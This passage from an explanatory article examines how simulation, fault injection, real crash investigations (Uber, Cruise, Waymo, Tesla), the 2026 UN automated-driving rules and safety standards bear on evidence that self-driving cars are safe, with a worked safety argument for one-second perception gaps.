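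The NTSB's final report, published in 2019, also found that the software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. After detecting an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking system during automated driving. The operator behind the wheel was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

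Many of these factors probably pass the but-for test. With stable classification, the software would have had several seconds to predict the woman's path, and an attentive operator could have braked. Any one of several repairs would probably have been enough, unlike in the example with the worn brakes. A tool that stops at the first component whose replacement prevents the crash would report perception, and would never report the operator because she is not a software component.

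To expose the problem in simulation, engineers would have had to inject classification changes that also erased the woman's tracking history. Deleting her from the simulated object list would not have exposed it, since the car had her on its list most of the time. Piazzoni and colleagues injected a similar fault, random tracking losses, in 2020.

Exposing the one-second delay, by contrast, required no injected fault, because any simulation in which a hazard appears at short notice would have shown the car waiting before it braked. Such tests could not have assessed the operator or the company's supervision of her, because a simulated car normally has nobody behind the wheel.

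### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about six metres. In its technical root-cause analysis for Cruise, the engineering firm Exponent traced the dragging to this misclassification.

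The impact and the dragging have different causes. If the software had located the collision correctly, the car would still have hit the woman, but it would then have stayed where it was. Pulling over is a sensible response to a minor side impact because it clears the lane. The part of the software that chose this response worked as designed but had the wrong information.

An injection campaign could have revealed the danger by corrupting one value, the location of the impact, but only if the simulation kept running after the collision. The simulations by Nascimento and colleagues and by Popov and colleagues both stop at the first collision. This is a natural choice for counting crashes, but it leaves out whatever the car does to an injured person afterwards. The simulator would also have needed to represent a person under the car, and the engineers would have needed to think of that situation.

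### A simulated human driver in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the child was crossing in the middle of a block in a school zone at about 8:30 a.m.

According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the child came out from behind a tall SUV, and the car detected the child "as soon as they began to emerge". It braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before the impact. Waymo added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph (23 km/h). *Waymo Driverless Vehicle Hits Child in California* quotes the company's conclusion that the event "demonstrates the critical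 value of our safety systems".

This simulated counterfactual of a real crash replaces the entire ADS with a model of a human driver, whereas the tool by Wan and colleagues replaces one component with an ideal one. The counterfactual's result depends on what else the simulation holds fixed.

The two impact speeds imply a small difference in reaction time. Suppose the car and the human driver both approach at 17 mph and brake at 7 m/s². Slowing to 6 mph takes 3.6 metres, and slowing to 14 mph takes 1.3 metres. The human driver would therefore start braking 2.3 metres further on, or 0.3 seconds later. A computer could quite plausibly have that advantage over an attentive person.

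But an attentive person might not have approached at 17 mph. Suppose the driver still reacts 0.3 seconds later than the car but passes the parked SUV at 12 mph (19 km/h). From that speed, the driver needs 2.1 metres to stop and has at least 2.0 metres left after the extra delay. The driver either stops just before reaching the child or touches the child at about 2 mph. Approaching 5 mph slower thus more than makes up for the slower reaction, and the 14 mph figure does not show whether a careful driver would have slowed down.

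The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is interested in the car's approach. In the notice opening its investigation, NHTSA (2026) notes that the crash happened within two blocks of an elementary school during drop-off hours, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. According to McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026), the agency will examine whether the car was cautious enough for these surroundings and how Waymo intends its cars to behave in school zones.

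Peer reviewers can check whether the driver model reproduces how quickly people brake in recorded conflicts, but they can't check in advance whether the inputs for this crash were right, such as when a person in the driver's seat could first have seen the child. A roof-mounted sensor and a seated driver have different views around an SUV. Attentive drivers also vary, so a range of impact speeds would be more informative than the single figure of 14 mph.

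The comparison is strict on Waymo in one respect, because it uses a model of a fully attentive driver, and real drivers are sometimes tired or distracted. But a favourable comparison in one crash is little evidence of how the cars perform overall. To measure overall performance, Waymo would have to apply the same model to every serious conflict its cars get into, including those in which the modelled driver does better.

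If Waymo's account of the detection is correct, perception did not fail, and injecting a perception failure would not have reproduced the crash. Engineers would have needed to simulate a child hidden behind a parked vehicle, without injecting any fault. Even ideal substitution would give an ambiguous answer. If the ideal perception component reports hidden objects, the simulated car slows down in time and the tool identifies perception as the cause. If the component reports only visible objects, the collision still happens and the tool identifies the planner. The result depends on how the engineers define "ideal" and does not establish what speed is reasonable past a row of parked cars near a school.

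NHTSA disclosed its investigation on 29 January, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Hit Child Near Elementary School* (2026). The investigation is a preliminary evaluation, an early stage before the agency decides whether a defect exists. The NTSB published its first findings on 3 March and describes them as preliminary and subject to change. Public opinion formed faster than the official findings. College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School* describes critics who saw a dangerous experiment on public streets and defenders who saw proof that the car was safer than a human driver. The published facts are consistent with the car approaching too fast and then reacting very well.

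### What data from the road add

Vehicles in service reveal failures that no engineer thought to inject. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Because such incidents happened on the road, nobody has to show that the failure could happen outside a simulator.

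Road incidents can also show that a repair has not worked. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its robotaxis in Atlanta and Austin drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. The company said that it had fully deployed the correction by 17 November, but according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, NHTSA found that most of the reported incidents happened after that date. On 6 November 2026 the agency opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

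Incidents after a repair prove that the problem still exists, but investigators cannot tell from their number alone whether the repair helped. Suppose a fleet has 20 incidents in 10 million km before a software change and 30 in 40 million km after it. The count rose, but the rate fell from 2 to 0.75 per million km. If people also started watching the cars more closely and so reported a larger share of incidents, the true rate fell even more. Investigators also need the distance driven or, better, the number of stopped school buses the cars encountered.

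The incidents don't show which component was responsible either. A car may pass a school bus because it fails to detect the stop arm, or because it detects the arm and plans the wrong response. The two look the same from the outside, so investigators need the car's internal records to tell them apart and a rerun with corrected perception to confirm the explanation.

Crashes in poor visibility are harder to trace to perception when a human driver is also involved. In October 2024, NHTSA began to investigate Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The system requires constant supervision by a driver, so it is not an ADS in the sense used here. Each crash raises at least two but-for questions: whether the system would have responded in time in clear conditions, and whether an attentive driver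 would have intervened.

Simulations make the first explanation plausible. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested how well five publicly available detectors recognise a stop sign under various conditions. Poor light, for instance from fog or a low sun, degraded detection most. They compared the distance at which the detectors recognised the sign with a car's stopping distance. At 30 mph, with a one-second reaction time, a car needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt. A detector that recognises the sign at 40 metres therefore leaves enough room to stop on a dry road but not on a wet one.

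The study's evidence comes mainly from simulation, with a qualitative check against recordings from a real vehicle. It shows that low sun and fog can delay detection in camera-based systems of this general kind, but it can't show whether they did so in a particular Tesla, which runs different software. To determine that, investigators would need the images from the crash and the software version that processed them.

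Severe crashes are also too rare to give reliable rates. Suppose a fleet has two severe crashes involving a perception failure in 100 million km. That count is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 0.24 and 7.2 such crashes per 100 million km, a thirtyfold range. Splitting the two crashes by weather, road type or software version would leave almost nothing to count. Minor incidents are more common, but they are a poor substitute if the failures behind them differ from those behind severe crashes.

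Investigators also cannot rerun a crash on the road, for example by sending the same child out from behind the same SUV while the car approaches at 12 mph. They can reconstruct the crash from the car's recordings and vary it in a simulator, but they first have to show that the unaltered reconstruction reproduces the crash. Even then, they cannot confirm from the recordings how the pedestrian would have reacted if the car had braked earlier.

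## What regulators, standards and published safety cases require of simulated evidence

An approval authority has to judge an autonomous vehicle before it goes on the road, and much of the evidence it receives comes from simulators. New UN rules set out what a manufacturer must show before an authority accepts such evidence, but the authority still decides how much is enough.

### The UN rules of 24 June 2026

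On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. It voted on them twice because its members belong to two different treaties, as The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains. Under a 1958 agreement, countries accept each other's vehicle approvals without further checks. More than half of its 62 parties voted, all in favour. The United States, Canada and China do not belong to that agreement. They were among 13 countries that added the rules to a 1998 agreement, which does not require countries to accept each other's approvals.

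The two votes produced a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation, which take effect in different ways. United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 agreement of the UN Regulation, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July 2026. Unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, it will be adopted and enter into force on the same day, at the end of January 2027. The UN Regulation will therefore take longer to enter into force than the "roughly one month" from the vote that UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

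The June vote established the Global Technical Regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle rules. The regulation does not yet bind any manufacturer. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to start adopting some or all of the text into national law, and must give its reasons in writing if it decides it cannot.

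Both sets of rules require the manufacturer to submit a safety case, have an audited safety management system, and show that its simulators, test tracks and road trials are credible sources of evidence. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, stresses that no single validation method is sufficient, so a developer still needs track tests and road data no matter how much it has simulated.

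According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the management system and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The developer in the running example therefore has to propose and defend a claim about one-second gaps. The authority can challenge the claim and may ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

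In comments on the draft, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group representing carmakers, supported combining simulation, track and road tests but objected to the section on simulation credibility. It called the section extremely prescriptive because some requirements cover the qualifications of individual staff, and complained that the section gives no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation.

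The second complaint is fair, but a single benchmark for all simulators would not help much. An error of half a metre in the stopping distance can turn a stop 30 centimetres short of a pedestrian into a collision, but it doesn't matter if the car stops ten metres short. The acceptable error therefore has to depend on the claim that the simulator supports. Guidance on applying the rules may give examples, but it was still a draft in spring 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) describes further restructuring planned before a September meeting.

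The Alliance also objected to a clause in the draft under which the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions". Read literally, this would forbid a collision after a one-second gap however rarely such gaps occur, which would make the fourth step of the inference, weighing the risk, pointless. The Alliance wants the clause rewritten in terms of the draft's general standard, the absence of unreasonable risk. An argument that multiplies a failure rate by a crash probability fits that standard much better than it fits an absolute ban.

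### Injected failures and monitoring in service

The new rules cover failures as well as normal driving and critical traffic situations. Under the older UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, an authority can test the system's response to a failure by feeding it the output signals that a faulty unit would produce. The authority must do this for at least one unit, but the regulation excludes simultaneous failures from the check.

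This check is fault injection at a component's output. It can reveal that the car fails to respond when its lidar stops sending data, but not how the car performs when fog affects the camera and lidar together. A few runs also cannot establish the probability of a crash.

After approval, manufacturers must report what the rules call critical and significant occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, a safety researcher who worked on the rules, says learning from deployment is one of their key features.

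Occurrence reports are a poor way to count perception failures, though. In the running example, about 70% of real gaps end without a crash, and many of those would leave nothing to report. A developer that relies on reportable events will learn about the gaps that did harm but underestimate how often perception fails, so it still has to search its own recordings for the others.

### How to assess a simulator's credibility

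*A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024) adopts a definition of credibility as the quality that elicits belief or trust in simulation results, and concludes from it that nobody can produce credibility objectively. Engineers can, however, produce evidence that a simulation is valid for a purpose, and an assessor can then decide whether to trust it.

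The UN forum endorsed guidelines on credibility assessment in November 2024, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2024) records. The EU had already included credibility assessment in Regulation 2022/1426, its rules for approving fully automated vehicles. According to a recital in the text on EUR-Lex, authorities need criteria for judging the manufacturer's validation results, "in particular validation results from virtual toolchains". A toolchain is the full set of linked programs, covering traffic, sensors, driving software, tyres and brakes. A UN regulation on driver-supervised assistance systems also has an annex on credibility assessment.

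For the one-second gap, a credibility assessment would go roughly like this:

1. The developer states the intended use, for example to estimate how often the car hits a crossing pedestrian after a one-second gap, at up to 50 km/h on dry roads.
2. It lists the simulator's assumptions and known limits, the origin of its data, the software versions, and the experience of the people who run it.
3. It verifies the code, which means checking that the programs solve their equations correctly. Halving the time step, for instance, should hardly change the stopping distance.
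4. It validates the simulator by comparing its results with physical tests.
5. It estimates how uncertain the simulated results are.
6. It justifies any use of the simulator beyond the scenarios in which it made the comparison.

Verification and validation catch different mistakes. A tyre simulation can pass verification because it solves its equations correctly, but fail validation because those equations are wrong for a damp road.

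To validate a simulator, the developer needs to choose a measure and a tolerance before seeing the results. For example, it might require the simulated stopping distance to be within half a metre of the distance measured on a track. If it picks the tolerance afterwards, it can make almost any simulator pass. The developer also needs to compare the simulator with track tests that engineers did not use to tune the simulated brakes.

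More simulation reduces the uncertainty that comes from variation between runs, but not the uncertainty that comes from ignorance. Suppose the engineers know only that the car brakes at between 6 and 7.5 m/s². From 50 km/h, it needs between 12.9 and 16.1 metres to stop. If the pedestrian reappears 15 metres ahead, they can't determine by simulation whether the car would hit her. A million runs at 7 m/s² would all end in a safe stop and a million at 6 m/s² would all end in a collision, so the engineers need to measure the braking.

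Engineers who use a simulator beyond its validated scenarios need to explain why its model still holds there. If the simulator agrees with track tests at 30, 40 and 50 km/h, most people would accept its result at 45. At 70 km/h the car needs about 27 metres to stop, compared with 14 at 50 km/h, so engineers would have to explain why the brakes and tyres still behave as the model assumes, or test a few hard stops at that speed. They would need separate evidence for fog, because braking tests in clear weather don't show how fog affects what a camera sees.

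A simulation campaign that injects perception failures can go beyond the validated scenarios without anybody noticing. If perception worked in every physical drive used for validation, every simulated run with a perception gap is an extrapolation, even if it matches those drives in other ways, such as a speed of 50 km/h on the same dry track. At least some of the physical tests therefore need an injected gap.

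A simulator that passes all six steps has passed only for the stated use. Lambertenghi and colleagues call this a bounded assessment, which does not establish robust perception or unrestricted performance. They find that the simulation frameworks of NVIDIA and Bosch also tie each assessment to the claim it supports.

### Good models that add up to a bad simulator

*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) compares five credibility frameworks. It finds that the EU rules provide a useful baseline but are general, qualitative and aimed more at certification than at scientific rigour. Its more serious objection is that all five frameworks assess single models. Simulating an automated car requires many models at once, and it is unclear how to combine their separate assessments into one for the whole simulation.

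In the running example, suppose the simulated car stops two metres short of the pedestrian. The brake model is 5% too strong, which makes the stopping distance 0.7 metres too short. The tracking model picks the pedestrian up again 0.1 seconds too early, and at 50 km/h the car travels 1.4 metres in that time. Together the errors come to 2.1 metres, so the real car would hit her. Yet each error fits within the two-metre margin, so two separate teams could each report that their model is accurate enough.

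In this case, adding up the errors would be enough to expose the problem. Problems are harder to expose when one model changes the conditions in which another operates, as when hard braking tilts the camera and the detector loses the pedestrian again. A validation test of the complete toolchain would include that interaction, but only in the scenarios tested. Developers probably need to test the models separately to find out which one is wrong, and test the complete toolchain to find out whether the errors matter.

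### What the standards add

ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, requires the developer to look for conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, evaluate the known ones, and show that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. It accepts simulation as one of several methods. Because the standard also covers unknown conditions, simulating every failure on the engineers' list is not enough to satisfy it.

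UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, concerns the safety case itself. It lists many topics and pitfalls that a developer's argument has to address, but sets no pass marks for the vehicle. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken in service that can show when a claim in the safety case is no longer true. For the running example, one indicator could be the number of pedestrians per 10,000 encounters who vanish from the object list for half a second or more.

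ISO/TS 5083 (2025) is closer to a guide for the whole development process. It covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems, including how to combine simulation with physical tests. The three documents are compatible, so a developer could use ISO 21448 to find the dark coat, ISO/TS 5083 to plan the tests, and UL 4600 to check the argument. None of them specifies a crash rate that a simulator must reach.

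Euro NCAP, the European programme that awards safety stars to new cars, has a narrower purpose. Its virtual protocol permits idealised perception, so the simulated car may receive the true positions of other road users. The test then shows whether the car brakes or steers properly when given those positions. In an injection experiment, this would be the control condition, do(no failure). This is worth measuring, and manufacturers can run the test in many variations. But a car with excellent planning could do very well even if its detector missed people in dark coats, so a good result doesn't indicate how often perception fails.

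### SMIRK, a safety case inside a simulator

Companies rarely publish a complete safety case. In 2022, Markus Borg and colleagues published one for SMIRK, an open-source demonstrator that brakes automatically for pedestrians. They released the software with the safety case, which they described in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*.

When SMIRK's radar reports an object on a collision course, one neural network searches the camera image for a pedestrian and a second checks whether the image resembles the training data. The car brakes only if the first network finds a pedestrian and the image passes the second network's check, which is meant to prevent emergency stops for things that aren't people. The safety case follows AMLAS, a University of York method that covers a learned component's safety requirements, data, training, testing and integration, in that order.

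Borg and colleagues claimed a complete safety case for the learned component of SMIRK within a deliberately minimal operational design domain, a simple rural road in a commercial simulator. They did not claim that SMIRK would be safe in a real car. This restriction removes the hardest part of the problem, which is showing that simulator results hold elsewhere, because SMIRK is used only in the simulator. The training and test images came from the same simulated world.

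On a real road, the second network could itself become a hazard that tests in the simulator would not show. It rejects images that do not resemble the training data, and real people differ in many ways from simulated ones. It might overrule a detector that correctly found a woman under an umbrella, because no simulated pedestrian carried one.

One of SMIRK's requirements limits gaps in detection. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, taken at ten images a second, the system may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one image. This permits long gaps if they are rare enough. A one-second gap covers ten images and causes 12 of the overlapping five-image sequences to fail. If 1% of sequences may fail, one such gap can occur in every 1,200 images, or every two minutes with a pedestrian in view. If each encounter lasts ten seconds, that is one gap in 12 encounters, compared with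 1 in 10,000 in the running example.

This calculation shows that meeting the requirement would not be enough for a car that can't tolerate such gaps, but it doesn't measure how often SMIRK has them. A limit on the longest gap at each distance would suit such a car better than a percentage of good sequences.

SMIRK's safety case relies on tests of a real detector on simulated images instead of injecting failures into the object list. A more recent framework, presented in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chandra Shekar, 2026), is closer to injection. It generates simulated scenarios that include perception uncertainties and links them to the hazards and safety goals that developers must identify under ISO 26262. The simulations produce measures such as the minimum distance and the severity of any remaining collision.

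These links show a reviewer which safety goal a test run concerns. The run still isn't evidence about a real road, because the framework includes no rates of actual perception failure and no paired physical tests. Werling and colleagues' framework for BMW provides more of the risk calculation, but its published example uses illustrative numbers. Neither publication is a complete safety case built on injected perception failures.

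### A written argument for the one-second gap

The argument for the running example can be fairly short. Its top claim, for one software version within the ODD, is that one-second gaps in detecting crossing pedestrians add no more than 20 crashes per million km. The claim does not cover crashes with other causes.

Each of the four steps becomes a sub-claim. Safety engineers use "defeater", a term from philosophy, for a finding that would undermine a claim.

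| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| In the simulator, the car hits the pedestrian after 5% of gaps by day and 40% at night, and almost never without a gap | Closed-loop runs with and without the gap, and logs that confirm when each gap occurred | Runs with the injection tool switched on but nothing deleted differ from runs without the tool |
| Real perception has such a gap in 1 of 10,000 encounters, and 70% of the gaps occur at night | Recordings from the current software, with the true positions of pedestrians from an independent source | A second search finds many gaps that the first one missed, or a new detector replaces the one recorded |
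| On the road, no more than 55% of night-time gaps and 5% of daytime gaps lead to a crash | A credibility assessment, and physical repeats of randomly chosen simulated passes | The real car hits the dummy in too many cases in which the simulated car stopped |
| The added risk is acceptable | The calculation from the other three, injury severity, and a limit set beforehand | The calculated risk exceeds the limit, or crashes in service do |

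The defeaters don't all work in the same way. If a second search finds twice as many gaps, the claimed failure rate is false. If the developer replaces the detector, the old rate may still be right, but the recordings no longer support it. A safety case has to respond to both defeaters, but in the second case the developer needs new recordings and may not need a safer car.

With the best estimates, the added risk is 0.5 × 0.0001 × 0.295, or about 15 crashes per million km. The limit of 20 is about a third higher, and that margin has to cover all the uncertainties combined.

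If the estimate of 1 gap in 10,000 encounters comes from 100 gaps in a million encounters, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 122 per million. At that rate, only about 33% of gaps overall could lead to a crash without exceeding the limit of 20 crashes. If the daytime figure stays at 5%, the night figure could be no higher than 45%, so the 55% in the third sub-claim would be too high.

This also raises the number of track tests needed. Under the night-time limit of 55%, 11 track repeats of simulated passes without a collision were enough. Under a limit of 45%, the safety case holds only if the real car crashes in no more than about 8% of the cases in which the simulated car stopped, so the developer needs 37 such repeats. A team responsible only for the third sub-claim would have stopped at 11 and reported success.

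The developer also has to decide in advance what a single collision would mean. If the real car hits the dummy once in 11 repeats, the rate of wrong passes could be as high as 36%, and the third sub-claim fails even under the generous limit. The developer could instead plan 18 tests from the start and allow one collision. But if it keeps adding tests until the result passes, the stated 95% confidence no longer holds.

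Monitoring in service can later undermine the fourth sub-claim. If the true rate were exactly 20 crashes per million km, a fleet would have 30 or more in its first million km only about 2% of the time, so 30 crashes would be good reason to withdraw the claim. Investigators must be able to tell which crashes followed a gap, so the car has to record its object lists and enough raw sensor data to show who was missing from them.

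The argument covers only gaps of one second, so shorter and longer ones need their own estimates. It also doesn't justify the limit of 20 crashes per million km. If the developer sets the same limit for each of 50 other hazards, the total can reach about a thousand even though every hazard stays within its limit.

### Can scenario tests support a claim about total risk?

The argument about the gap uses scenario tests statistically. Engineers stage a particular situation many times and multiply the crash rate by how often the situation occurs. There is disagreement about whether they can estimate a car's entire risk this way.

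Supporters of scenario testing point out that a manufacturer would otherwise have to drive an impractical distance before approval, a problem that *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* calls the "approval trap". Scenario testing avoids much of that driving because engineers can skip the uneventful kilometres. If they know how common each scenario is, they can add up the risks, as Werling and colleagues do.

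Critics doubt that the tested scenarios represent real driving. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, even *Safety First for Automated Driving*, an industry white paper, lists representativeness and the uncertainty of simulation among the challenges for statistical safety arguments. Reweighting the results can correct for an excess of difficult scenarios if engineers know how often each one occurs on the road. If an expert picks 500 scenarios because they are interesting, no such weights exist, and a 99% pass rate applies only to those 500 scenarios.

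Scenarios that nobody has listed are harder to deal with. Suppose a catalogue covers 99% of encounters, and the car crashes in one in a million of those. If it crashes in one in a thousand of the remaining 1%, its overall crash rate is about 11 in a million, eleven times the rate measured on the catalogue. Running more tests from the catalogue doesn't help, since none of them contains the missing encounters.

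Engineers can measure how much a catalogue leaves out by checking new traffic recordings against it. If 300 randomly chosen encounters all fit, they can be 95% confident that the catalogue misses less than 1% of encounters. To show that the missing encounters add less than one crash per million encounters, even if every one of them ends in a crash, they would need about three million encounters, or six million km at the running example's rate. That is still a lot of driving, but human drivers can collect the recordings, and most of them stay useful after a software update, whereas a test drive provides evidence only about the version tested. The recordings may become outdated if the new version behaves so differently that it gets into situations the recorded cars never met.

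Comparing the car with a reference driver doesn't require knowing how common each traffic conflict is. Waymo's method for testing collision avoidance, which Lambertenghi and colleagues cite, connects chosen scenarios and acceptance criteria to a defined objective. If the car does better than a model of an attentive human in a fixed set of conflicts, the claim about that set is sound. This doesn't show that the car crashes less often overall, because the car may get into more conflicts than the human would.

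The Alliance for Automotive Innovation also wants measurable criteria for specific scenarios in place of the UN requirement to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, which it argues regulators can't currently quantify. Such criteria would make approval more predictable, but manufacturers could then optimise their cars for the published scenarios, as they already can for consumer crash tests. An authority could reduce this problem by choosing some scenarios itself and keeping them secret until the test.

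The critics are right about total risk until someone measures what the catalogue misses. Their case is weaker against the claim about the one-second gap, because that claim covers one kind of encounter, which engineers can define in advance and count in recordings. The weights used in the claim are still uncertain, but it is clear which data would correct them.
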